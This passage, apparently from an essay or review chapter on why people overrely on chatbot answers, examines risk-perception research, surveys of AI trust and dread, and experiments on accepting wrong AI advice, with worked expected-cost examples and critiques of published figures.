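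The negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is usually small, though. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of unlawful file-sharing, reports an average correlation of −0.12 in the work of Finucane and colleagues, and correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books in its own data. A correlation of −0.20 means perceived benefit accounts for 4% of the variation in perceived risk. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found that the relationship held across several kinds of risk and different ways of asking. Its strength depended on cognitive reflection, the ability to question the first answer that comes to mind.

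Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 hazards, and the 1978 study found none either. This is weaker evidence against the affect heuristic than it looks, because in the 2013 study one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no individual's liking for a technology could affect both scores.

If the heuristic applies to chatbots, a man who gets good recipes from a chatbot for a year might grow fond of it, and his fondness might make its answer about ibuprofen seem safe. The heuristic could also explain why the trust questionnaire used by Yankouskaya and colleagues produced a single factor.

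### Trusting the people in charge

Someone who can't judge a technology may judge the people responsible for it instead. *Social trust* is trust in the companies and authorities that make and regulate a technology. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that social trust matters most where people lack knowledge. For example, a person who knows nothing about pesticides will see them as safe if he trusts the regulator. A keen cyclist already knows the dangers of cycling, so her opinion of the transport ministry should not affect how risky she thinks it is. The idea became influential, but the original evidence came from only 91 people.

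In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people, who each rated 33 hazards. They kept the original questions almost word for word and preregistered their main analysis, and their results contradicted the original finding. The participants' average age was 27, and more than half were students in Germany and the Netherlands, so the claim could still hold for other groups. But the original participants were students too, and this test was far larger.

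Pauer and colleagues then analysed how much personal control people felt they had over each hazard, on a scale from much less than they would like to much more. These analyses suggested that people rely on their trust in authorities when they feel they have too little control, whether or not they feel they know too little. Earlier studies by some of the same researchers, on COVID-19, meat and climate change, had suggested the same. The new analyses were exploratory, which makes a chance result more likely, so the result is promising but needs confirmation.

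Most people have neither knowledge of nuclear power nor control over it, but a chatbot user can have one without the other. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* distinguishes risks that people take on themselves, where trust is mainly confidence in their own judgment and sources, from risks that someone else controls. The risk from a chatbot's answer has elements of both. The company controls how the model works, but a user who asks about a drug decides whether to call a pharmacist, so he can have plenty of control over what happens next even if he knows nothing about drugs.

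Siegrist (2021) reviews the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people asked. He also warns that most of the studies are surveys, which show little about causes.

### Seventeen tasks for an AI

Researchers have since turned the method on AI, for example in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). The most useful example for present purposes is Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, because it measures both the qualities of tasks and several kinds of trust. In March 2025 they surveyed 923 adults aged 20 to 69 in German-speaking Switzerland. The participants rated 17 tasks instead of 30 hazards, and two qualities instead of nine. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how objective each task was,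 how high the risks were in the event of an error, and how far an AI should do the task instead of a human. Seven of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Preferred AI involvement | Objectivity | Risk in the event of an error | Want no AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 66.8 | 59.3 | 40.2 | 2.3% |
| Making a weather forecast | 62.0 | 63.0 | 41.2 | 4.1% |
| Grading a high-school math exam | 48.9 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 9.6% |
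| Composing a song | 32.8 | 33.4 | 25.3 | 16.6% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 32.7 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 12.9% |
| Driving a car | 28.5 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 21.0% |
| Delivering a court judgment | 21.6 | 63.0 | 71.1 | 23.7% |

Few people wanted to keep AI out altogether, even from the courts. To explain the differences between tasks, Michel and Siegrist averaged the ratings for each of the 17 tasks over all 923 people and ran a regression on the averages. People wanted more AI in more objective tasks when risk was held constant (standardised beta = 0.8), and less in riskier tasks when objectivity was held constant (beta = −0.7). Together, objectivity and risk accounted for half of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.50).

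The paper contains two slips that could mislead readers. In the abstract, subjectivity increases how much people want AI involved in a task, but in the tables and text, objectivity does. The table also lists the unstandardised coefficient for risk as −0.07, which is outside its own confidence interval of −1.09 to −0.22. Rerunning the regression on the published task averages reproduces the coefficient for objectivity and the R squared, but gives −0.66 for risk. At that value, people wanted AI to do about 7 points less of a task for every 10 points of extra risk.

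The result for risk is more robust than the one for objectivity. Participants rated only two of the 17 tasks, composing a song and writing a novel, as more subjective than objective. Without these two tasks, the coefficient for risk hardly changes (−0.71), but the one for objectivity falls from 1.06 to 0.76 and is no longer statistically significant. The survey is therefore good evidence that people want less AI where errors have serious consequences, but much weaker evidence that they want more of it in objective tasks generally.

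Michel and Siegrist's question about risk is the closest they came to asking about the loss from acting on an error, which is L in the rule for checking. They didn't ask how often people expect an AI to be wrong. Someone who gives diagnosis a high risk score may still believe a chatbot almost never gets a diagnosis wrong.

### Trust in AI and distrust of it

In the same survey, Michel and Siegrist measured trust with eight statements about AI, and the answers fell into two groups. The first, which they called AI-trust, has six statements that are mostly about competence, such as "AI makes fair decisions" and "AI is trustworthy". The second, AI-distrust, has only two statements, that AI can intentionally do bad things and that it can intentionally give wrong advice.

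People with more AI-trust wanted more AI involvement, but AI-distrust made no significant difference. Fear of AI may still matter, because the two distrust statements are about bad intentions, which are a small part of what people might fear. Someone could think it absurd that a chatbot would want to hurt them and still be terrified that it will get a dose wrong. The scale doesn't measure that dread. People can also agree that an AI *can* give wrong advice on purpose without expecting it to. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people decide how much AI to allow by how competent they think it is, which seems plausible.

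Social trust was related to wanting more AI only indirectly, through trust in AI. People who trusted AI providers and regulators tended to trust AI more, and so to want more of it. People who trusted strangers more tended to trust AI slightly less. The data come from one round of questions, so the causal directions in the model are assumptions.

The model accounted for 25% of the differences between people in how much AI they wanted for objective tasks, but only 6% for subjective ones. Michel and Siegrist report that trust worked in much the same way for both kinds of task. They call this counterintuitive because it contradicts Siegrist's older claim that trust matters more when people lack the knowledge to judge for themselves. Anyone can tell whether they like a song, but few can tell whether a diagnosis is right, so trust should matter more for diagnoses. The gap between 25% and 6% appears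 to fit that claim, but it may come partly from the measurement. The objective score draws on 14 tasks and the subjective score on only two, so the subjective score contains more noise, which no model can explain.

### From tasks to people

The regression on 17 tasks shows why people in general want less AI in court than in weather forecasting, but not why one person wants more AI than another. Suppose Carla rates the risk of an error at 20 for a weather forecast and 60 for a court judgment, and would let an AI do 60% of the forecast and 20% of the judgment. Dev rates the risks at 40 and 80, and would let an AI do 80% and 40%. On average, the riskier task gets less AI, but Dev sees more risk than Carla in both tasks and still wants more AI in both.

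Critics have made this objection to the whole paradigm. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers pointed out in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* (2005) that most studies had used average ratings, so nobody knew whether the model was missing differences between people. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues note in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (2007) that averaging also exaggerates the strength of the relationships. Kim, Kim and Kim report in *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* (2020) that in an earlier analysis of individual ratings, differences between people or measurement error accounted for more than 60% of the variance.

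In the Swiss survey, averages hide much of the variation between people. Answers to a typical task have a standard deviation of about 26 points, roughly twice that of the averages for the 17 tasks, which is about 13. Some of the variation within a task comes from careless use of the slider, but much of it is probably real disagreement. Researchers studying overreliance have to explain this kind of difference between people, such as why one user accepts a false answer and another doesn't.

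### From hazards to advisers

Unlike a nuclear power station, a chatbot gives advice, and the reply that could harm the user is also their main evidence about whether to believe it. A clear and sensible reply may reassure them whatever they thought of AI beforehand. The nine scales don't measure how well a chatbot's replies are worded.

People asked to rate the risk of AI might be thinking of AI in general or of their own use of a chatbot. AI in general resembles nuclear power in that it is new, ordinary people have little say in it, and some of them expect a catastrophe. Asking a chatbot about back pain is more like riding a bicycle. The user chooses to do it, has done it many times before, and feels able to stop at any time, and a mistake would hurt one person. If the two do sit in opposite corners of the map of perceived risks, this would help explain how people can be gloomy about AI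 and still accept a chatbot's answers. But that placement is a guess based on the definitions of the map's axes, and a survey would have to ask about both to test it.

The theory may also fail here because the man could dread a bleed, or another night of back pain, without dreading the chatbot at all. Fear of a bleed might make him call a pharmacist, but pain might make him want to believe the first answer that lets him take a pill.

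### From acceptance to reliance

Fox-Glassman and Weber told their participants, as Fischhoff and colleagues had in 1978, that the task was rather like voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns. Deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice is a different task. A man may believe that the law should keep AI out of medicine and still take a pill on a chatbot's advice, because it is late and his back hurts. Michel and Siegrist likewise used sliders to measure how far people think an AI *should* do a task, and their survey did not require anyone to accept or reject an AI's answer.

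People can find a higher perceived risk more acceptable than a lower one. In the 2013 study, handguns had the highest risk score (77), but on average people considered their current level of risk about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored 50, yet people wanted them to be five to eight times safer.

Risk research bears less directly on overreliance. It explains much more about how willing people are to accept a chatbot's answers than about how well they choose which ones to accept. Dread, for example, might make someone reject more of a chatbot's claims, true and false alike, without making her better at telling them apart. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, choosing well mattered more than willingness to accept answers.

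### Four predictions about overreliance

Despite those gaps, the theory makes predictions specific enough to be proven false. Michel and Siegrist's survey can't test them because it didn't measure behaviour, familiarity or perceived control.

If dread works for chatbots as it does for nuclear power, people who fear the consequences of a wrong answer should accept fewer answers and check more of them, so they should overrely less and underrely more. The effect should be stronger for fear about the question at hand than for fear of AI in general, which may be about robots or jobs. If frightened people accept wrong answers as often as everyone else, dread explains their opinions of AI but not their overreliance.

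Regular use should make a chatbot seem less new and mysterious, so familiar users should feel safer and accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. This is the least certain of the predictions, because in the 2013 data the better-known hazards seemed riskier. Regular users may instead learn where the chatbot goes wrong, and so accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by measuring how often users follow right answers and wrong answers separately, but not from a simple correlation between use and trust. That correlation could also arise because people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, a theory Kim and colleagues discuss. Someone might conclude that he trusts his chatbot because he keeps using it.

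A user who believes that she can steer the chatbot, catch its errors and limit the damage is also likely to feel safer. She is then likely to accept more answers without checking and to overrely more, unless her belief is correct and she acts on it. Her overreliance would therefore depend on the gap between the control she feels and the control she uses. Exploratory results from Pauer and colleagues suggest that when people feel they have little control, whether they accept an answer is likely to depend more on whether they trust the company behind the chatbot.

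Siegrist and Cvetkovich's claim implies that the nurse will judge the answer about ibuprofen by what she knows about warfarin, while the man has little to go on except trust. Experts should therefore overrely less, and trust should predict who accepts wrong answers mainly among people who don't know the subject. The failed replication counts against the prediction about trust, although it studied opinions about hazards, not whether people accept advice. A fair test would have to let both the nurse and the man look things up, because otherwise his errors wouldn't count as overreliance.

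## Dread and the expected cost of an error

The man with the bad back might fear AI itself, because he has read that it will take jobs, run wars or escape human control. He might also fear that this answer about ibuprofen is wrong and that he will bleed. Both fears can count as dread in the risk researchers' sense, but only the second has much to do with whether he should check the answer.

In the notation of the rule for checking, the expected cost of accepting an answer is (1 − p) × L, where 1 − p is the chance that the answer is wrong and L is the loss if it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 recipe in 10 wrong, with a loss of 5 units for each bad recipe, and 1 drug question in 50 wrong, with a loss of 10,000 for each bad answer. The expected cost is then 0.5 for a recipe and 200 for a drug answer. A user who dreads AI as a technology dreads it equally in both cases. Her dread might make her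 warier of everything the chatbot writes, but it gives her no reason to worry more about a drug answer than about a recipe.

### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 adults whom they recruited to resemble the German population. The survey covered 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely they were, how risky for the participant personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100. In their preprint, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) list the averages for every scenario, including these:

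| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |
| independently writes news | 55.5 | 50.3 | −4.3 | −23.2 |
| decides on medical treatments | 29.7 | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
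| advises me in uncertain times | 16.4 | 19.6 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| helps me with what I have to do | 39.4 | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| talks with old people in care | 34.0 | −5.9 | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| Average of all 71 | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |

Only 16 of the 71 scenarios got a positive overall value, including the ones most like ordinary chatbot use. This fits the guess that people see AI in general and their own chatbot use as very different risks, although the survey measured risk and benefit, not dread and unknown risk.

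The risk ratings are hard to interpret. Participants rated AI destroying humanity as less risky to them personally than AI writing the news, perhaps because they thought it unlikely. That would suggest they understood "risk" as something like probability times loss, but likelihood and risk were barely related across all 71 scenarios (r = 0.15).

Risk ratings for medical diagnosis depend heavily on what the survey asks. Michel and Siegrist asked Swiss respondents how high the risks were *in the event of an error*, and diagnosis scored 72 out of 100. German respondents, asked about the risk of AI diagnosis itself, rated it well below the average scenario. The two surveys used different scales in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may assume both a high L and a high p for diagnosis, and so see no need to check.

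### How much weight people give to risk

Brauner and colleagues ran a regression on the 71 scenario averages to see how risk and benefit combine into overall value. The coefficient was 0.672 for benefit and −0.490 for risk. (The preprint's abstract gives 0.710 and −0.504, but its table agrees with the published figures.) A scenario with 10 points more benefit scored about 7 points higher overall, and one with 10 points more risk scored about 5 points lower. The model accounted for 96.5% of the variation between scenarios.

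If the midpoint of each scale counts as neutral, most of the German public's low opinion of AI comes from risk. For AI in warfare, risk lowers the predicted value by about 33 points (0.490 × 66.4) and lack of benefit lowers it by about 15 (0.672 × 23.0). For the average scenario, the figures are 17 and 3. The researchers conclude that benefits influence opinion more than risks do. That is true of a 10-point change, because benefit has the larger coefficient, but it doesn't mean that people dislike AI mainly for its lack of benefits.

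The 96.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because averages hide disagreement between people, as critics of the psychometric paradigm have long complained, and because asking whether something is "useful or useless" is similar to asking whether it is "positive or negative".

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), which first appeared as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compares the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI experts. Its regressions use each person's own average ratings, which avoids the problem of averaging over people. Among the public, risk had about half the weight of benefit (coefficients of −0.361 and 0.703). Among the experts, it had just under a third (−0.195 and 0.623). The experts also saw less risk than the public (19.3, compared with 34.7) and more benefit (15.3, compared with −5.2).

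This is a second analysis of one public sample, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. The experts came from the researchers' own contacts and from a list of published authors, and most worked in Germany. The data also don't show which group's weights are right. An AI researcher may discount risk because she knows how the systems fail, or because ten years of building them has biased her in their favor.

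Members of the public who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it (r = −0.64). That link is far stronger than the one in the study of file-sharing. Each person's score averages 15 ratings, which reduces noise and raises the correlation, but the result is still what the affect heuristic predicts if people rate everything AI might do from one general feeling about it. Such a feeling could easily affect how someone sees a chatbot. The participants had no chatbot answers to accept or reject, so the study did not test whether the feeling also affects what people do with those answers.

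### Catastrophe and present harms

Dread might even make people less careful. Someone preoccupied with human extinction could have less attention for dull, immediate problems such as a wrong dose. Commentators have similarly complained that public debate about extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce worry about present problems, such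 as biased decisions and job losses, which remained much greater. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding and regulators.

So a few headlines can increase people's fear of catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Still, most of the present harms in these experiments affect society rather than the individual user. Worrying that employers use biased hiring software is different from worrying that a chatbot is wrong about one's own medication. Misinformation is closer to a personal risk, but people tend to think of it as something that fools others. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, so their experiments don't show how readers would have treated a chatbot's reply.

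### Worry about a health chatbot

In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked about situations much closer to the man's. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Each participant imagined two situations in which they had a health condition and used a chatbot, either to ask questions or to summarise a letter. Half imagined physical conditions, such as anaemia, and half psychological ones, such as an eating disorder. Everyone was given one condition that people find easy to discuss and one that is more sensitive.

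After each scenario, participants rated the chatbot's benefits, ten of its risks, and their own willingness to use it. On five-point scales, they rated the risks almost as high as the benefits (3.54 and 3.65 on average), but perceived benefits predicted willingness much better. With both in the model, people one standard deviation higher on perceived benefits were 0.51 standard deviations more willing to use the chatbot, while people one standard deviation higher on perceived risks were 0.16 standard deviations less willing. Willingness to share personal information followed the same pattern (0.46 and −0.18).

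The topic's sensitivity barely mattered, with average willingness at 2.83 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones. A sensitive topic is one that is awkward to talk about, not one where a mistake is dangerous, so this result isn't evidence that people ignore the stakes. Beets and colleagues looked for conditions of similar severity to keep L as constant as they could. In their published examples, the patient has already seen a doctor or psychologist, so a bad answer is less likely to do harm.

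The risk score has a similar problem. It averages ten risks, including leaks of private information, so someone could score high by worrying about hackers while believing all of the medical advice. Beets and colleagues suggest that benefits weigh more because people feel them at once, whereas they may discover that advice was bad only after it has hurt them. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that worry will protect people as they read an answer. But the participants were imagining a condition and a chatbot, and people with real back pain may weigh the benefits and risks differently.

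### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five behavioural experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Only some participants had access to AI advice.

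The researchers picked details that are seldom described online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. They did this because, if the AI had usually been right, people who stopped saying "I don't know" could have been making good use of it.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the AI. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

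The other three experiments added financial stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The third and fourth experiments included a reminder of these stakes with every question, and the fourth also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know": no money | "I don't know": money | Correct: no money | Correct: money |
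|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, participants weren't penalized for a wrong guess, so they had no strong reason to say "I don't know", and those who typed in the AI's answer might just have been trying to be helpful. The drop in accuracy is clearer evidence of overreliance. People with AI got about a third as many questions right as people without it, so some of them must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. People with AI were also far more confident. In the second experiment, confidence averaged 76 on a 100-point scale with AI and 30 without it.

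When a right answer gains as much money as a wrong one loses, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. In the third experiment, people without AI who played for money got 27% right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents, a large loss for a task with a basic payment of 30 pence.

Money made people more careful. In the second experiment, those who could request advice asked for it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't. In the third, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. Money increased the share of correct answers among people with AI in all three experiments. In the third and fourth, it made no difference to accuracy among people without AI, so the gain probably came from ignoring bad advice rather than trying harder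 to remember the film. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the figures are clear. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on saying "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. Money increased those responses by at most nine points in either group, and a large gap remained between people with and without AI.

The payments change L without affecting anyone's fear of AI, so these experiments are a fairly clean test of whether people are more careful when an error costs more. Among people with AI, average confidence was almost the same with payments (74) as without them (76). They seem to have become more cautious because a mistake would cost more, not because they thought mistakes were more likely. The effect was modest, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that incentives also did not eliminate the acceptance of wrong AI answers in experiments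 by Shaw and Nave. But ten cents is a small loss, and the risk of a serious bleed might have a larger effect.

As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, the study was designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models often got the same film questions right, apart from the one about the vehicle, so people used to such models had some reason to believe the answers they saw.

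When almost all of an AI's advice is wrong, people can also become more accurate by distrusting it indiscriminately. If a participant ignores the AI at random on one question in six, her accuracy will probably improve. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would usually be rejecting a correct answer. The gains in the table therefore can't show whether money made people better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to take any.

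### The argument that dread protects users

The idea that a healthy fear of AI protects people from its mistakes depends on five linked claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

1. *People who dread AI see more risk in the chatbot they use.* This is plausible if one general feeling lies behind all their ratings. But the German averages put warfare and a helpful assistant far apart, and the researchers don't report whether the people most afraid of the one were also warier of the other. In the Pew survey, Americans under 30 were both the gloomiest about AI and the likeliest to use a chatbot.

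2. *People who see more risk in a chatbot are less willing to use it.* Beets and colleagues found this, but the link was weak and concerned imagined use. In Michel and Siegrist's survey, distrust of AI's intentions made no significant difference to how much AI people wanted. If the claim is true, it creates a trap for researchers. The most frightened people will not be using chatbots at all, and a study that recruits only regular users will miss whatever protection their fear gives them.

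3. *Frightened people who use a chatbot anyway still feel the risk when they read its answer.* None of these studies tested this, and it may well be where the argument fails. A person can fear AI because of robots and unemployment, then read two tidy paragraphs about ibuprofen and find nothing in them to be afraid of.

4. *People who expect an error to cost more accept fewer wrong answers.* This has the best support. It fits the film experiments and also the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which higher pay reduced overreliance. Both used money, however, and fear may work differently. A frightened person might check more, or might grab the first reassuring answer.

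5. *They don't reject too many right answers in the process.* The film experiments can't test this, because the AI gave hardly any right answers. A defender of dread could drop the claim and care only about wrong answers, but then the safest user is the one who never asks a chatbot anything, including whether two drugs are dangerous together.

None of these studies measured both dread of AI and acceptance of wrong chatbot answers in the same people. The surveys measured fear or perceived risk but not behaviour, and Marcoccia and colleagues measured behaviour without asking about fear. So there is evidence that the prospect of worse consequences from an error makes people somewhat more careful, but it doesn't show that dread of AI has the same effect.

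A simple experiment could test whether headlines about catastrophe help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, a warning about how a wrong answer to the next question could harm them, or something unrelated. Everyone would then answer questions with a chatbot that is usually right, and could look things up. Comparing how often each group follows right and wrong answers would show whether the headlines make people reject more of the wrong ones, and how many right ones they reject as well. The warning is more likely to help than the headlines because it draws attention to the harm from an error when that harm is large, but it could also scare people into rejecting good advice.

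## Familiarity and regular use

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year without anything bad happening may not fear it at all. Whether that experience has made them safer depends on what they learned from it. "Familiarity" can mean having heard of chatbots, using them often, or having seen them fail, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect.

Having heard of chatbots seems to matter least for trust. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* reports a survey that followed a sample of Dutch people as ChatGPT became famous. The public quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but exposure to news about it didn't change what people thought of its effect on society.

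Risk research has not settled whether people who use a chatbot regularly learn where it goes wrong or only come to feel that it is safe. The second is more likely if they don't notice most of its errors.

### A hundred answers and two noticed errors

Suppose a user sees 100 answers from a chatbot, ten of which are wrong, and she notices two of the errors. If she assumes she has noticed every error, she will infer an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. Now suppose that acting on an error loses her 100 units and that a fully reliable check uses 5. Checking an answer prevents an average loss of 10 units, but she thinks it prevents a loss of only 2, which is less than the check uses, so she doesn't check.

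More use won't correct a user's estimate of a chatbot's error rate if she keeps missing most of the errors. If 1,000 answers contain 100 errors and she notices about 20, she will still think the rate is 2%, and she will be more confident than she was after 100 answers. A statistician who counted only the errors she noticed would put the rate between 0.2% and 7% after the first 100 answers and between 1.2% and 3.1% after 1,000, a narrower range that still excludes the true rate of 10%.

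She could correct the estimate if she knew that she catches only one error in five, but she could only learn that by checking answers that look fine. If she picked 20 answers at random and checked each one thoroughly, she would find two errors on average. There is about a 12% chance that the 20 answers would contain no errors, but her estimate would not be systematically too low.

Unnoticed errors can also mislead her about where the chatbot fails, because people are best at noticing errors in subjects they already know. If both of the errors she caught were about her own job, she may conclude that the chatbot is weak on that subject and reliable on law and medicine, where she has noticed none.

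The results of following a chatbot's advice can also mislead users. People usually discover that a recipe is bad when they cook it. But if a dangerous answer about combining two drugs harms only 1 in 20 of the people who follow it, the other 19 will remember it as good advice.

### Frequent users trust chatbots more

Surveys fairly consistently find that people who use chatbots more also trust them more. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans in December 2024 about the trustworthiness, fairness and risks of chatbots. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group participants with similar patterns of answers. The scores below are averages on five-point scales.

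| | Hesitant Skeptics | Cautious Trusters | Confident Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Use chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |
| Likelihood of false or unhelpful answers | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Trust in chatbots' reliability | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Compared with other people, frequent users had three times the odds of being Confident Adopters and about a quarter of the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics, after adjustment for age, income and five other characteristics. The risk questions are useful because they measure how *likely* people think chatbots are to produce bad answers, which is close to 1 − p in the rule for checking. The match is imperfect because two of the four statements behind the score in the table are about chatbots being less helpful in some languages or to some social groups.

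Cautious Trusters expected more bad answers than Confident Adopters did, yet trusted chatbots' reliability just as much. About 15 of the 37 Hesitant Skeptics used chatbots more than once a week, so frequent use doesn't require much trust. The division into three groups is somewhat uncertain. Five groups had better fit statistics, but Tolsdorf and colleagues chose three, partly because three were easier to interpret.

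Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, measured use separately from other kinds of familiarity in a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among the rest. Those who called themselves highly familiar with language models trusted it no more than the others (3.21 versus 3.25). Those who said they understood how the models work trusted it slightly less than those who didn't or weren't sure (3.06 versus 3.35). This difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so it needs confirmation. But if use raises trust and understanding lowers it, the two effects may cancel out when a survey asks only about "familiarity".

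The researchers also interviewed four students, two of whom described learning from checking ChatGPT's answers. A postgraduate in biomedical AI had begun to trust it for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. A computer-science undergraduate came to trust it more because the answers he verified were "accurate or close enough". Their trust changed in opposite directions, as it should have if they were responding to what they found.

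Larger and more specialised surveys also link use to trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found a moderate association among 934 people (β = 0.31), although one of the three parts of its trust scale was negatively associated with use when the researchers analysed all three together. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more for political information.

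All four surveys measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers. Evidence on behaviour is much scarcer. *The Decision to Verify* relates familiarity to checking, and some experiments on planning events relate usage to reliance. However, in 2025 Ibrahim and colleagues described the link between usage and reliance as only potential.

### Trust first or use first?

Like KFF's poll, these surveys can't show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them. The Edinburgh analysis predicts trust from use, and the Chinese one predicts use from trust.

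The correlation could arise even if nobody's trust ever changed. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 50 of them trust it. Ten of those who trust it stop using it, as do 30 of those who don't. A survey would then find that 67% of the remaining users trust the chatbot (40 out of 60), compared with 25% of those who stopped (10 out of 40). It would look as if use built trust, when the people who didn't trust the chatbot were just more likely to stop using it.

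Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some had a personalised model and some didn't, but in every group participants rated the model as more competent after each session, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and as more useful, by about 0.12. They also became slightly more willing to take its advice, though they didn't find its replies any more appropriate.

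This looks like growing comfort without much learning, since people can rarely tell within five days whether relationship advice has worked. Still, every participant talked to a model, so there was no comparison group, and people who disliked the conversations may have been among the 10% who dropped out. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether participants would accept impossible suggestions from an AI, but only once, at the end, so the test can't show whether five days of use had made them more overreliant.

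Over longer periods, trust can fall before it rises. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Their trust in AI fell, levelled off, then rose above its starting level, while their concerns about AI's technical performance and handling of data fell throughout. Almost all of the students were women in the humanities and social sciences. AI also improved a great deal in those 18 months, so the students may have been responding to better products rather than to their own experience.

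Zhang's data offer some support for the idea that trust comes first. Eighteen months later, students who had trusted AI more at the start were more likely to intend to keep using it (β = 0.40). However, the analysis didn't adjust for their initial intentions, so it can't show that trust changed their plans.

Programmers get unusually good feedback, because bad code often fails to run. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. Right after first using it, 49% of students reported more trust and 17% reported less. After using it for a longer project, 39% reported more and 37% reported less. Some students may have lost trust after running into Copilot's mistakes.

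An office pilot produced a similar split. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after eight weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software (*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, 2026). Average trust hardly changed, but 40% of the employees who began as "Skeptics" moved to a more positive group, and 68% of the "Champions" moved to a less enthusiastic one.

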